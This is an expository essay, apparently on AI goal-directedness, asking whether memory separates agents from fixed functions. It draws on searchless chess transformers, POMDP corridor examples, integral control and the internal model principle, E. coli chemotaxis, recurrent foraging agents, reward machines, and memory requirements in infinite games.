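Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess player that comes close to a direct test. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. They then used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in each position, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. A single copy of Stockfish would take about 8,864 days to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

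They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. They divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins, and the network learned to predict the right bin for a given position and move. The network is therefore an ordinary classifier whose classes are ranges of win percentage. To play, a small program runs the frozen network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected score. This is still a search in the broad sense of scoring candidates and choosing the best, but it goes only one move deep and does not evaluate the opponent's replies.

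The player reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz (fast) games on Lichess. On the Elo scale used here, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. Memorisation cannot explain the result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions appeared in training.

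However, the same player was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because online ratings are much higher than those from face-to-face play.

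#### Draws by repetition

The network's input describes the current position, including castling rights and the fifty-move count, but not the earlier positions, so the network cannot distinguish a position's first occurrence from its third. Suppose the player is winning and its highest-scoring move leads to a position that has already occurred twice. The move would turn the win into a draw by repetition, but the network gives it the same high score as before.

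Ruoss and colleagues handled this outside the network, with a program that checks whether a move would complete a threefold repetition and, if so, replaces the move's score with 50 per cent. This prevents the immediate mistake, but the player still can't plan ahead to avoid a forced repetition. It fails because its input leaves out part of the state, so the theorem's guarantee for memoryless policies no longer applies.

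A more thorough solution is to put the missing facts into the input. Leela's networks receive the current position and the seven before it. *UniMaia* (2026) describes an extra input for each of these positions that marks whether the position had occurred before. The network is still a fixed function without memory, and the surrounding program keeps the record of past positions.

#### Dithering in won games

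The player had another problem in overwhelmingly winning positions. Several moves would fall into the top bin, and it would choose among them more or less at random. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. It might switch to another winning line on the next turn, and each delay gave it another chance to blunder. Ruoss and colleagues say that both this problem and the repetition problem can be solved only with some access to the game's history.

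That seems wrong for dithering. The training data gave every forced checkmate a score of 100 per cent, so training did not favour quicker ones. If each move of delay reduced the score by 1 per cent, a mate in three would score 97.0 and a mate in five 95.1. A player that could predict these scores accurately would get closer to checkmate with every move, without remembering its earlier plans. Leela has an optional term of this kind that favours shorter wins. Ruoss and colleagues addressed the problem by using Stockfish to choose the move when the top five all scored above 99 per cent, which adds search but no record of earlier plans.

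#### Stronger networks since 2024

Several later networks have beaten the 2024 player without using search. Monroe and colleagues tested a 191-million-weight network trained on Leela's self-play games. In a tournament where the 2024 network was rated 2299, theirs reached 2374 when it chose a move in a single forward pass, with about one fifty-sixth of the computation, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. Miłosz and colleagues trained the released version further through self-play without search, but gained only about 17 points (± 8).

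Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe a newer Leela network with 240 million weights as near-superhuman without search. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026), their paper rates the network at 2987. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 in Lichess blitz. There is little evidence from slower games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) mentions a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, and Miłosz and colleagues noted in August 2026 that nobody had tested such networks at classical time controls.

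Search still improves play a great deal. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network's rating rose from 1,658 to 3,251 when the program ran 100,000 searches per move. But this gain doesn't depend on memory between moves, because the program could discard the whole search after each move.

A closer test of memory is to remove past positions from a network's input. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used a version of a Leela network that sees only the current position, and found that it represents some future moves internally. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes this version's performance as equivalent to the original's.

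History is more useful for predicting people's moves than for finding the best one. Monroe and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in human games. It was right 54.0 per cent of the time when given only the current position and 55.4 per cent when also given seven earlier positions. Using 31 earlier positions brought no further gain. The improvement was greatest for weaker players. Earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, which the current position does not show, but the best move does not depend on those plans.

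### Same moves, different rules

These results show that a memoryless system can play well, but they don't settle whether it pursues a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two players of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). One reads the board and the rules, then runs minimax, which works through every possible continuation, assumes the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up the position in a table that someone has already filled in with the same moves.

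The minimax player and the table play identically, so any measure based only on their play under the normal rules, including MacDermott and colleagues' score, must give both the same result. If we reverse the win condition, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, while the table keeps making moves that lead to three in a row and loses to almost anyone. Shah thinks the minimax player looks as if it is trying to win and the table doesn't, because assuming a goal helps us predict what the minimax player will do in new circumstances.

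Neither player has to remember anything between turns, so memory can't explain the difference. The cleaning robot shows the same thing. If its owner starts rescuing it for free, the best policy is to clean until the battery is flat, which is worth 70.1 from a full battery instead of 52.6. A robot following the three-entry table would still recharge when the battery is low. A program that solved the Bellman equation afresh from the current rewards would switch at once, even if it erased all its working after every step.

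The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Shah's minimax player receives the rules as an input, while the table receives only the board. A minimax program with the old win condition built in would fail too, and a table with a second set of entries for the reversed game would pass. A better comparison is how many changes each player can handle without someone rebuilding it. By that standard, the 2024 chess network is somewhere in between. It copes with ordinary positions it has never seen, but *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that its play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places.

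A commenter on Shah's post suggested that creating the table involved goal-directed behaviour, even if the table itself has no goal. Shah agreed that some goal or specification must have determined which of all the possible moves went into the table, but said it need not be inside the finished system. The bottle cap in the previous section is similar, since its designer did the searching. We therefore cannot tell from good play alone whether the goal is in the player or was only in its maker.

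### Memory or a feedback loop?

The chess network and an image classifier are both frozen functions, but their outputs have different effects. When the chess program plays the network's preferred move, that move helps determine the next position the network sees. A photo classifier's label normally has no effect on the next photo. We can write the chess player's situation as two equations:

y_t = f(x_t) (the system's output)

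x_(t+1) = h(x_t, y_t) (the next input)

Here h is the world's response, including the opponent's reply. The function f is memoryless, but f and h together have state, because the effects of each action persist in the world. For the photo classifier, y_t does not appear in the second equation.

An image classifier that labels pictures of a road "too far left", "centred" or "too far right" only sorts them when it is run on old photographs. But it could also be connected to the steering of a slow car, so that "too far right" moves the car 15 centimetres to the left and "too far left" moves it 15 centimetres to the right. If "centred" covers anything within 10 centimetres of the middle, a car that starts 40 centimetres too far right moves to 25 and then 10, and stays there. If a gust then pushes it 30 centimetres to the left, it ends up 20 centimetres too far left, and one correction brings it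 back to within 5 centimetres of the middle. The classifier has the same weights and still remembers nothing, but the car, road and classifier together now fit Flint's definition of an optimising system.

Giving the classifier a memory instead would have a much smaller effect. It could count the off-centre pictures in the album and attach the running total to each label. It would then have state, but still no influence on its inputs. In this example, the missing loop explains the difference between sorting and steering better than the missing memory does.

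An experiment by Miłosz and colleagues shows that a test on separate inputs can miss a large change in what a memoryless system achieves when it acts repeatedly. They trained a copy of their chess network on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.85 to 96.80 per cent, but its playing strength fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. They attribute the drop to the choice of training positions. The puzzles came from a fixed collection, whereas in a game the network's own moves lead to positions that the collection may not represent. Puzzles also differ from ordinary positions in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of acting repeatedly.

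However, a loop alone does not give a system a goal. If an engineer swaps the two steering connections, the same classifier drives the car off the road. A frozen spam filter is also in a loop, because senders reword the messages it blocks, but this loop tends to make the filter less accurate. Some definitions of an optimiser do not require a loop. A program that runs minimax on a single chess puzzle and then shuts down is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although its answer never affects another input.

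The steering example also depends on the car moving slowly enough that only its position matters. At higher speeds, a car drifting left and a car drifting right could produce the same picture. They would need different corrections, and no rule based only on the current picture could give both.

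## Tasks in which part of the world is hidden

The drifting car is an example of partial observability, where the current observation does not reveal everything relevant about the world. The case for memory is strongest here, because comparing two pictures taken a moment apart would show which way the car was drifting.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process. It has the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards as an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The system receives o but not s′. If every state produced a distinct observation, the model would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process, in which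 some memoryless policy is always optimal.

### A corridor with two identical ends

In one example, a robot must reach the middle square of a three-square corridor. It starts on the left or right square with equal chance, and the two squares look the same to it. On each step it moves left or right. If it moves into the wall at either end, it stays where it is.

Until it reaches the goal, the robot gets the same observation at every step, so a fixed memoryless rule must give the same action every time. A robot following "always move right" reaches the goal in one step from the left square but pushes against the wall for ever from the right one. This rule succeeds half the time, and "always move left" does no better.

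A robot that flips a coin on each step has an even chance of moving the right way, whichever end it is at. The expected number of steps E satisfies E = 1 + ½E, so E = 2. The chance that it is still searching after ten steps is 1 in 1,024. Biasing the coin increases the average number of steps. If the robot moves right with probability p, the average is ½(1/p + 1/(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = ½.

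With one bit of memory, the robot can record whether it has tried moving right. It moves right the first time and left the second, so it needs one step from the left square and two from the right square.

| Policy | Chance of ever reaching the goal | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| always move right | ½ | infinite |
| flip a coin | 1 | 2 |
| one bit of memory | 1 | 1.5 |
| see which square it is on | 1 | 1 |

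Kaelbling (1996), in *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, gives a similar example. A robot going to a printer may end up in either of two halls that look identical but require different moves. Here too, any fixed memoryless rule takes infinitely many steps on average.

The half-step saving grows quickly with the length of the corridor. If there are ten identical squares on each side of the goal and the robot starts at one of the far ends, flipping coins takes 110 steps on average. Moving right ten times and then left until the goal appears takes 15 on average, and the robot needs only a counter with eleven values, which fits in four bits.

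### How much a memoryless policy can lose

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, use an even smaller world to show how badly memoryless policies can do. It has two states, 1a and 1b, which look the same, and two actions, A and B. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes the rewards. If the agent takes A in state 1a or B in state 1b, it gets −R and stays where it is. Either of the other two combinations gives it R and moves it to the other state, where repeating the same action gives it −R.

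With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted totals are:

| Policy | Total from the better start | Total from the worse start |
|---|---|---|
| see the state and choose accordingly | 10 | 10 |
| alternate A and B | 10 | 8 |
| flip a coin | 0 | 0 |
| always choose the same action | −8 | −10 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can make a fixed memoryless rule lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, that a random rule can do arbitrarily better than any fixed one, and that the best random rule can still do arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state. These gaps can be arbitrarily large partly because of the choice of units, since doubling R doubles every number in the table. But the losses also grow without limit if R stays at 1 and the discount factor approaches 1.

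They also show that there may be no single best memoryless policy. In a fully observable process, one policy is best from every state. In one of their partially observable examples, choosing one action more often raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, so the designer has to decide which matters more.

Alternating does nearly as well as seeing the state, but Singh and colleagues set it aside because the agent would have to remember how much time had passed. They wanted methods that could learn without memory, since estimating hidden states takes a lot of computation and usually requires strong assumptions, such as knowing how many states there are. That aim was reasonable, because memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*. But Kaelbling notes that finding the best memoryless policy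 is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### Belief states

The most thorough way to use the past is to work out how probable each hidden state is. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the system into two parts. A state estimator keeps a belief state, which lists the probability of every possible state of the world, and a policy chooses an action from the belief state alone. After action a and observation o, the estimator replaces the old belief b with a new one:

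b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old probabilities to calculate how likely each state is after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the observation more likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In their example, a robot moves along a row of four squares with the goal on the third. The other three squares look alike to the robot, and it is equally likely to start on any of them. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise.

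| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| after moving east without finding the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| after moving east again without finding it | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The first 0.450 for square 2 is the 0.333 on square 1 times 0.9, or 0.300, divided by 0.667. The divisor is the total probability left on the three ordinary squares, because the rest would have reached the goal. After two failures, the robot is probably on square 4 and should try going west.

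The belief state is a sufficient summary of the past, meaning that once the robot has calculated it correctly, no further detail of its history would improve its predictions or increase its expected reward. A single best guess would not be sufficient, because it leaves out how uncertain the robot is. A robot that is badly lost may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

Beliefs also follow a Markov process, so the result about memoryless policies applies again, with beliefs in place of states. The best action is a fixed function of the current belief. Only the estimator that maintains the belief needs memory, and it doesn't choose actions. An engineer could connect the same estimator to a wall display that shows the robot's probable position, where it would keep the same memory without pursuing any goal.

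### How many memory states a task needs

A belief state can take a lot of computation to maintain, and the system often needs to track much less. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a tiger behind one of two doors. On each step the agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the side with fewer reports. By that point the tiger is on the indicated side with probability 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97 per cent.

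The agent only has to remember the difference between the two counts, which runs from −2 to +2. The agent is therefore a finite-state controller, a device with a limited number of memory states, an action for each, and a rule for which memory state follows each observation. If listening is correct only 65 per cent of the time, the difference has to reach five before the agent opens a door, so the counter needs eleven values instead of five. The agent's goal is the same in both cases, and it needs the extra memory only because its hearing is less accurate.

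Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general limit on how large the best controller can be for a problem of a given size. For some problems that continue indefinitely, no finite controller is optimal, because the agent must be able to count without limit.

*My Brain is Full* (2013) treats a policy with k memory states as a memoryless policy in a larger world, whose state consists of the original state and the contents of the memory. The corridor robot with one bit is then a memoryless robot that reads and sets a switch, and a chalk mark on the floor could replace the switch. Anyone who uses memory to distinguish agents from functions must first decide whether the switch is part of the agent or part of the world.

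### Holding a quantity at its target

Control engineers face hidden quantities too. Suppose x is the amount by which a room is warmer than its target, and it changes at the rate

x′ = −x + u + d

where u is the controller's push and d is a disturbance from outside, such as sunlight. The controller can measure x but not d. The target is x = 0 and the disturbance is constant at d = 1. Without any control, x settles at 1.

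A memoryless controller might use u = −4x, which pushes harder as the error grows. Then x′ = −5x + 1, and x settles at 0.2. It cannot settle at zero, because the controller would stop pushing there and the disturbance would drive x up again. Multiplying the error by 99 instead of 4 would reduce the remaining error to 0.01. Wonham (2018) explains in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that error feedback alone can reduce the final error only through such high gain. But high gain amplifies sensor noise, and it can cause growing oscillations if the loop has a delay.

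The usual solution is to keep a running total z of the error, so that z′ = x, and use

u = −4x − 4z

When x and z both start at 0, the disturbance first pushes x up to about 0.16. The total z keeps growing as long as x is positive, so the opposing push from z grows too, and after five units of time x is down to 0.002. In the end x is zero, z is 0.25 and u is −1, which cancels the disturbance. If d rises to 2, z climbs to 0.5 and x returns to zero again. The controller never measures the disturbance, but its memory ends up holding a number proportional to it. Engineers call this integral control, the "I" in the widely used PID controller.

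Some memoryless controllers can also bring x to zero. One that could measure d would use u = −4x − d. A designer who expected d to stay at 1 could use u = −4x − 1, but if d then changed to 2, x would settle at 0.2 again. A switch that always pushes x back towards zero with force 2 would in theory hold it there by flipping infinitely fast, but a real switch would chatter around the target.

The controlled machine may also do the accumulating itself. The lecture notes *Integral action* give the example of a force that moves a mass. The mass accumulates past pushes in its velocity. According to the notes, control systems for such machines have integral action automatically.

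### The internal model principle

In 1976 Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham generalised the lesson of integral control to a large class of linear systems. Their result is called the internal model principle. Informally, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of outside signals, and keeps doing so when the system's parameters change slightly, must contain a model of whatever generates those signals.

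Wonham later proved a version that uses only sets and functions, with time in discrete steps. It has four conditions:

- Stability: from any starting point, the whole system settles into behaviour that the outside world determines.
- Perfect regulation: once it has settled, the error is exactly zero.
- Error feedback: as long as the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
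- Detectability: different states of the outside world eventually show up as differences in the controller's states.

Under these conditions, each state of the outside world corresponds to its own state of the controller, and the two change in step. This is because a controller with zero error receives no information from outside but must keep producing the right push, so it has to generate that push itself. The model of a constant disturbance is a stored number that doesn't change. A disturbance that varies as a sine wave requires an internal oscillator with the same frequency, and a running total would not be enough.

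The correspondence also gives a minimum amount of memory. If the disturbance can take ten different constant values, the controller needs at least ten states. One state is enough when there is only one possible value, which is why u = −4x − 1 works without memory when d is always 1. The controller that measures d needs no memory because it breaks the error-feedback condition, since it still receives information about d when the error is zero. Wonham also shows that if perfect regulation has to hold under a sufficiently rich range of changes to the system, error feedback follows from that requirement and need not be assumed.

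*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on the Alignment Forum, describes the principle's conditions as pretty strong and notes that everything in the proof is deterministic. It treats detectability largely as a matter of labelling, since two states of the world that never make any difference to the controller can be counted as one. A "model" in this sense is only a matching set of states, which is much less than the word usually suggests. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) starts by noting that it is unclear whether such models are formally related to the probabilistic ones that cognitive scientists attribute to people. The most important limit here is that the principle concerns perfect regulation, so it doesn't apply to the memoryless controller that settles at 0.2.

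### How E. coli compares now with a moment ago

Bin, Huang and colleagues review research on internal models in both engineering and biology in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is among the simplest living examples of useful memory. It swims towards nutrients such as the amino acid aspartate in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a largely random direction. The concentration around it at any one moment doesn't show whether it is swimming towards the source or away from it.

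A memoryless bacterium that swims at constant speed gains nothing in the long run by tumbling less often where the nutrient concentration is high. Once many such cells in a narrow tube have settled into a steady distribution, equal numbers cross any point in each direction, so half the cells there face each way. Tumbles then turn as many cells left as right, however often they happen, and the cells end up spread evenly along the tube. A memoryless cell would do better if it swam more slowly where nutrients were plentiful, because cells collect where they move slowly, as cars do on a slow stretch of road.

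*E. coli* instead extends its runs when the concentration is rising. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, compares concentrations over time. They moved cells abruptly from one uniform solution into another with more attractant, and the cells tumbled less for a while even though there was no gradient to follow. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg measured the timing in *E. coli*. They attached cells to glass by a flagellum, the rotating filament that drives swimming, and gave them short pulses of attractant. They found that the cells weight the past second positively and the three seconds before it negatively, and respond to the difference. This difference is zero when the concentration is constant, and about 2 per cent when it rises by 1 per cent a second, if the weights are roughly even within each period.

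The comparison depends on a fast reaction and a slow one:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate binds to the flagellar motors and makes the cell tumble.
2. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active within a fraction of a second. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps running.
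3. Meanwhile, the enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them from active receptors. The lower activity lets tags build up, and the extra tags gradually restore the receptors' activity.

The number of methyl groups lags a few seconds behind the concentration, so it serves as a record of the recent past. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues identified this as integral control. In simplified form, if A is the receptors' activity, A₀ its normal level and m the average number of methyl groups, then

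m′ = k(A₀ − A)

Like z in the room controller, m stops changing only when the error is zero, whatever the outside concentration. This requires the two enzymes to respond only to the receptors' activity, which is only approximately true. The feedback returns the receptors' activity to its target, not the bacterium's distance from food. This keeps the receptors sensitive to further changes, and because the return takes a few seconds, the cell can detect which way it is going.

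An animal with two separate sensors can measure the gradient directly. It can turn towards the stronger signal by an amount proportional to the difference between the two readings, using only its current readings. *E. coli* is about 2 micrometres long and swims roughly 20 micrometres in a second, so the concentration difference across a one-second run is about ten times the difference between the cell's two ends.

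In a smooth gradient, then, comparing two sensors can replace memory for this task, just as measuring d can replace the running total. Real animals seldom rely on this comparison alone. Their sensory cells adapt to recent stimulation, which is a kind of memory, and smells in moving air arrive in patches, so both sensors may detect nothing for a while. In experiments published in 2013, Kenneth Catania blocked one nostril of moles searching for food. The moles veered towards the open side, which suggests that they compare the two nostrils, but he concluded that they also compare successive sniffs.

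### Memory in trained networks

Engineers designed the running total and evolution produced the bacterium's methyl groups, but training can also produce such memories when a task rewards them. To study this, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a simulated foraging task, ForageWorld. An agent lives on a grid of 96 by 96 squares but sees only a window of 9 by 11, about 1 per cent of it. It has to find water and cows, sleep, and avoid predators. Cows run out where the agent has been eating and return slowly, so it has to leave a patch and come back later. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

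The main agents used a recurrent network with a hidden state of 512 numbers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the agents for 3 billion steps, then froze the weights and placed them in new arenas, so anything the agents learned about the layout had to be in the hidden state. The agents first made widening loops out from their starting point and back, and later travelled more directly between patches they had already found. They tended to return to patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and to avoid patches where they had met more predators.

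Agents with an ordinary feed-forward network in place of the recurrent one often got stuck moving in small loops and died much sooner. Kaelbling and colleagues had warned in 1998 that agents following fixed memoryless rules tend to get trapped like this. A recurrent network with a hidden state of only 64 numbers also did badly, so memory alone was not enough.

To find out what the memory contained, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position from its hidden state. The decoders did better than chance for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, but only for agents that were also trained to predict their own position relative to the start. Without this extra objective, decoding fell to chance, although the agents moved in much the same way and performed worse only in large arenas. Reward alone was therefore enough to produce some useful memory,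 but not memory from which the decoders could recover position.

The evidence for planning is weaker than the evidence for memory. An agent walking steadily towards a distant lake has a predictable future position whether or not it represents a plan. A decoder can also show that information is present without showing that the agent uses it. In an April 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan write that the task required memory in practice, whereas planning only helped. They add that it is very hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning or following a simple heuristic.

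Removing the recurrence was important because a network with room for memory may not be using it. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers often credit agents with memory because of their architecture, when the task can be solved without memory. They propose measuring the correlation horizon, the gap between an event and the decision that depends on it. If a sign appears only at step 0 and the agent needs it at step 30, the horizon is 31. An agent that receives only its last ten steps as input would have to store the sign somewhere else. If every horizon in a task is 1, the present observation is always enough, so good performance is no evidence of memory.

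### Failing at a task and lacking a goal

All these results concern how well a system can do a task. They don't show that a memoryless system cannot have a goal, because a system can have a goal without being able to achieve it well. A weak chess player who loses every game is still trying to win. The controller that settles at 0.2 isn't perfect, but it holds x much closer to the target than 1, the value x would otherwise reach. If something pushes x away, x returns to 0.2. This satisfies Flint's definition of an optimising system, as long as the target range includes 0.2.

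The short corridor is a harder case. The best memoryless policy there is to flip a fair coin, and a mouse that moved at random scored zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Nobody could tell from its choices alone whether a robot following this policy was built to reach the goal or just wanders.

But this is specific to a world in which the robot sees nothing useful until it reaches the goal. In the corridor with ten squares on each side, suppose that the two squares next to the goal look different from the rest and from each other. A memoryless robot can choose each step by coin flip until it reaches one of them, which takes 90 steps on average, and then step straight onto the goal. Only the last step can be distinguished from wandering, because the robot reliably moves towards the goal from either side, without remembering anything.

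## Goals and preferences that refer to the past

In the corridor, the robot needed memory only because it could not see which square it was on. Better sensors do not remove the need for memory when the goal refers to the past, because past events may leave no trace in the present world.

### A patroller with two rooms

A patroller works from a guard post between two rooms, A and B. It visits one room, returns to the post and chooses again. It earns 1 for its first visit and 1 for each later visit to a room other than the last one it visited. Nothing is hidden from the patroller, but everything looks the same after a visit to A as after a visit to B.

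A fixed memoryless rule therefore picks the same room every time. It earns 1 on the first visit and nothing afterwards. A patroller that flips a fair coin has an even chance of earning on each later visit. A biased coin does worse. If the patroller picks A with probability p, two successive visits differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. With one bit of memory, the patroller can record the last room and always choose the other.

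| Policy | Average reward from 100 visits |
|---|---|
| always the same room | 1 |
| flip a coin | 50.5 |
| one bit of memory | 100 |

How much memory helps depends on the exact goal. With ten rooms and the same rule, a patroller that chooses at random scores on about nine visits in ten, and one bit of memory is still enough for a perfect score, because the patroller can alternate between two rooms and ignore the rest. If the patroller scores only by visiting the room that has gone unvisited longest, random choice succeeds one time in ten, and a perfect patrol needs ten memory states to cycle through the rooms in order.

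### Tasks that no present reward can express

No reward that depends only on the present state and action can express the patroller's goal. Suppose a visit to A always earns a and a visit to B always earns b. The goal ranks A followed by B above two visits to A, which requires b > a. But it also ranks B followed by A above two visits to B, which requires a > b and so contradicts the first requirement.

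Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this problem in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing rewards. Alice might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions, as in the patroller's case. For each type, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present state.

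One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Bob must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so using the same action everywhere is also optimal. The reward therefore cannot single out the two intended policies. A similar problem arises with "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because making north, south, east and west all optimal on every square also makes zigzagging optimal.

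However, neither task requires memory. "Always go east" is a memoryless policy, and so is every other policy that Alice would accept. The difficulty is finding a reward that ranks these policies above all others. So a task that no present-state reward can express does not necessarily require memory. But if a task in a fully visible world does require memory, no present-state reward can express it, because any such reward would make some memoryless policy optimal.

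Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly all of the environments some sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues' theorem rests on counterexamples and does not give general conditions for when a reward exists.

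### Reward machines

A reward machine supplies the memory that an ordinary reward lacks. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it as a type of finite-state machine. It reads a label for each event, such as "visited A", changes state accordingly and outputs a reward. The patroller's machine has three states:

| Machine state | After a visit to A | After a visit to B |
|---|---|---|
| no visits yet | reward 1, go to "last was A" | reward 1, go to "last was B" |
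| last was A | reward 0, stay | reward 1, go to "last was B" |
| last was B | reward 1, go to "last was A" | reward 0, stay |

*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) notes that the state of the world and the state of the machine together form a Markovian state for the task. This lets engineers use standard reinforcement learning algorithms, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains. If nobody supplies the machine, an agent can sometimes learn it, and *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) presents a method for doing so through experiments. It also argues that history-dependent tasks are more the norm than the exception, partly because people describe many tasks as a series of milestones.

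A task with milestones does not always require internal memory, though. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office. The machine moves to its second state when the robot collects the mail, and delivery earns a reward only after that. A robot that can detect whether it is carrying the mail can identify the machine's state without remembering the pickup.

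A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. For example, it could not reward the patroller whenever it had visited A and B equally often. The patroller, however, needs only one bit of memory to meet this goal as often as possible, because alternating between the rooms makes the counts equal on every second visit. Checking whether a goal has been met can therefore take much more memory than achieving it. But if a jammed door sometimes forced the patroller into the wrong room, the patroller would have to track the difference between the counts, which could grow without limit.

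### Adding the bit to the world

Once the description of the world includes the last room visited, the patroller's task is an ordinary Markov decision process, and a memoryless policy is optimal again. Chess programmers do the same when they add repetition information to a network's input. With this larger state, the patrol is Singh and colleagues' two-state world from the previous section with different rewards, since the hidden state there was the last action. We can describe the same alternating behaviour as remembering the last room visited or as tracking a hidden part of the current state.

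The patroller still needs a record, because something has to update the bit after every visit and preserve it until the next. Like the corridor robot's chalk mark, the record could be outside the agent, for instance in a light above the door.

In principle, adding the complete history to the state description makes any task Markovian. But a lookup table would then need an entry for every possible history, and 20 visits to two rooms have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories. The last room visited has only two possible values, so the useful question is how little of the history a system has to keep.

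### How much memory different objectives need

Computer scientists have studied this question in games that never end. Two players, usually called Eve and Adam, move a token along the coloured edges of a graph, producing an infinite sequence of colours. The objective determines which sequences win for Eve. Both players can see the whole graph and the token, so any need for memory comes from the objective.

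*Characterising memory in infinite games* (2022) gives an example in which one position has two loops. Without memory, the player Eve would take the same loop every time and could not win, but two memory states are enough for her to win. This is similar to the patroller's problem, except that delay does not hurt Eve. If she only needs two colours to keep appearing, choosing a loop by coin flip each time would also work with probability 1.

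A strategy with k memory states chooses each move based on the token's position v and the current memory state m. *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (2025) calls the memory "chromatic" if its next state depends only on its current state and the colour of the edge just taken. A chromatic memory need not record which positions the token has passed through.

| Objective | What Eve wants | Memory needed on finite graphs |
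|---|---|---|
| discounted | a high total, with later payments worth less | none |
| mean payoff | a high long-run average | none |
| energy | a running total that never falls below zero | none |
| parity | an even number as the highest one that keeps recurring | none |
| Muller | an approved set of colours that keep recurring | finite |
| several averages at once | a high long-run average of each | sometimes unbounded |

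*Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs* (2022) lists the first four among the objectives that need no memory. All four depend on the entire sequence, so a goal can refer to history even if the player doesn't need to remember it. With a discounted total, for example, past payments change the final score but not which continuation is best. For Muller objectives, Büchi and Landweber proved that finite memory suffices on finite graphs, and Gurevich and Harrington extended the result to infinite ones.

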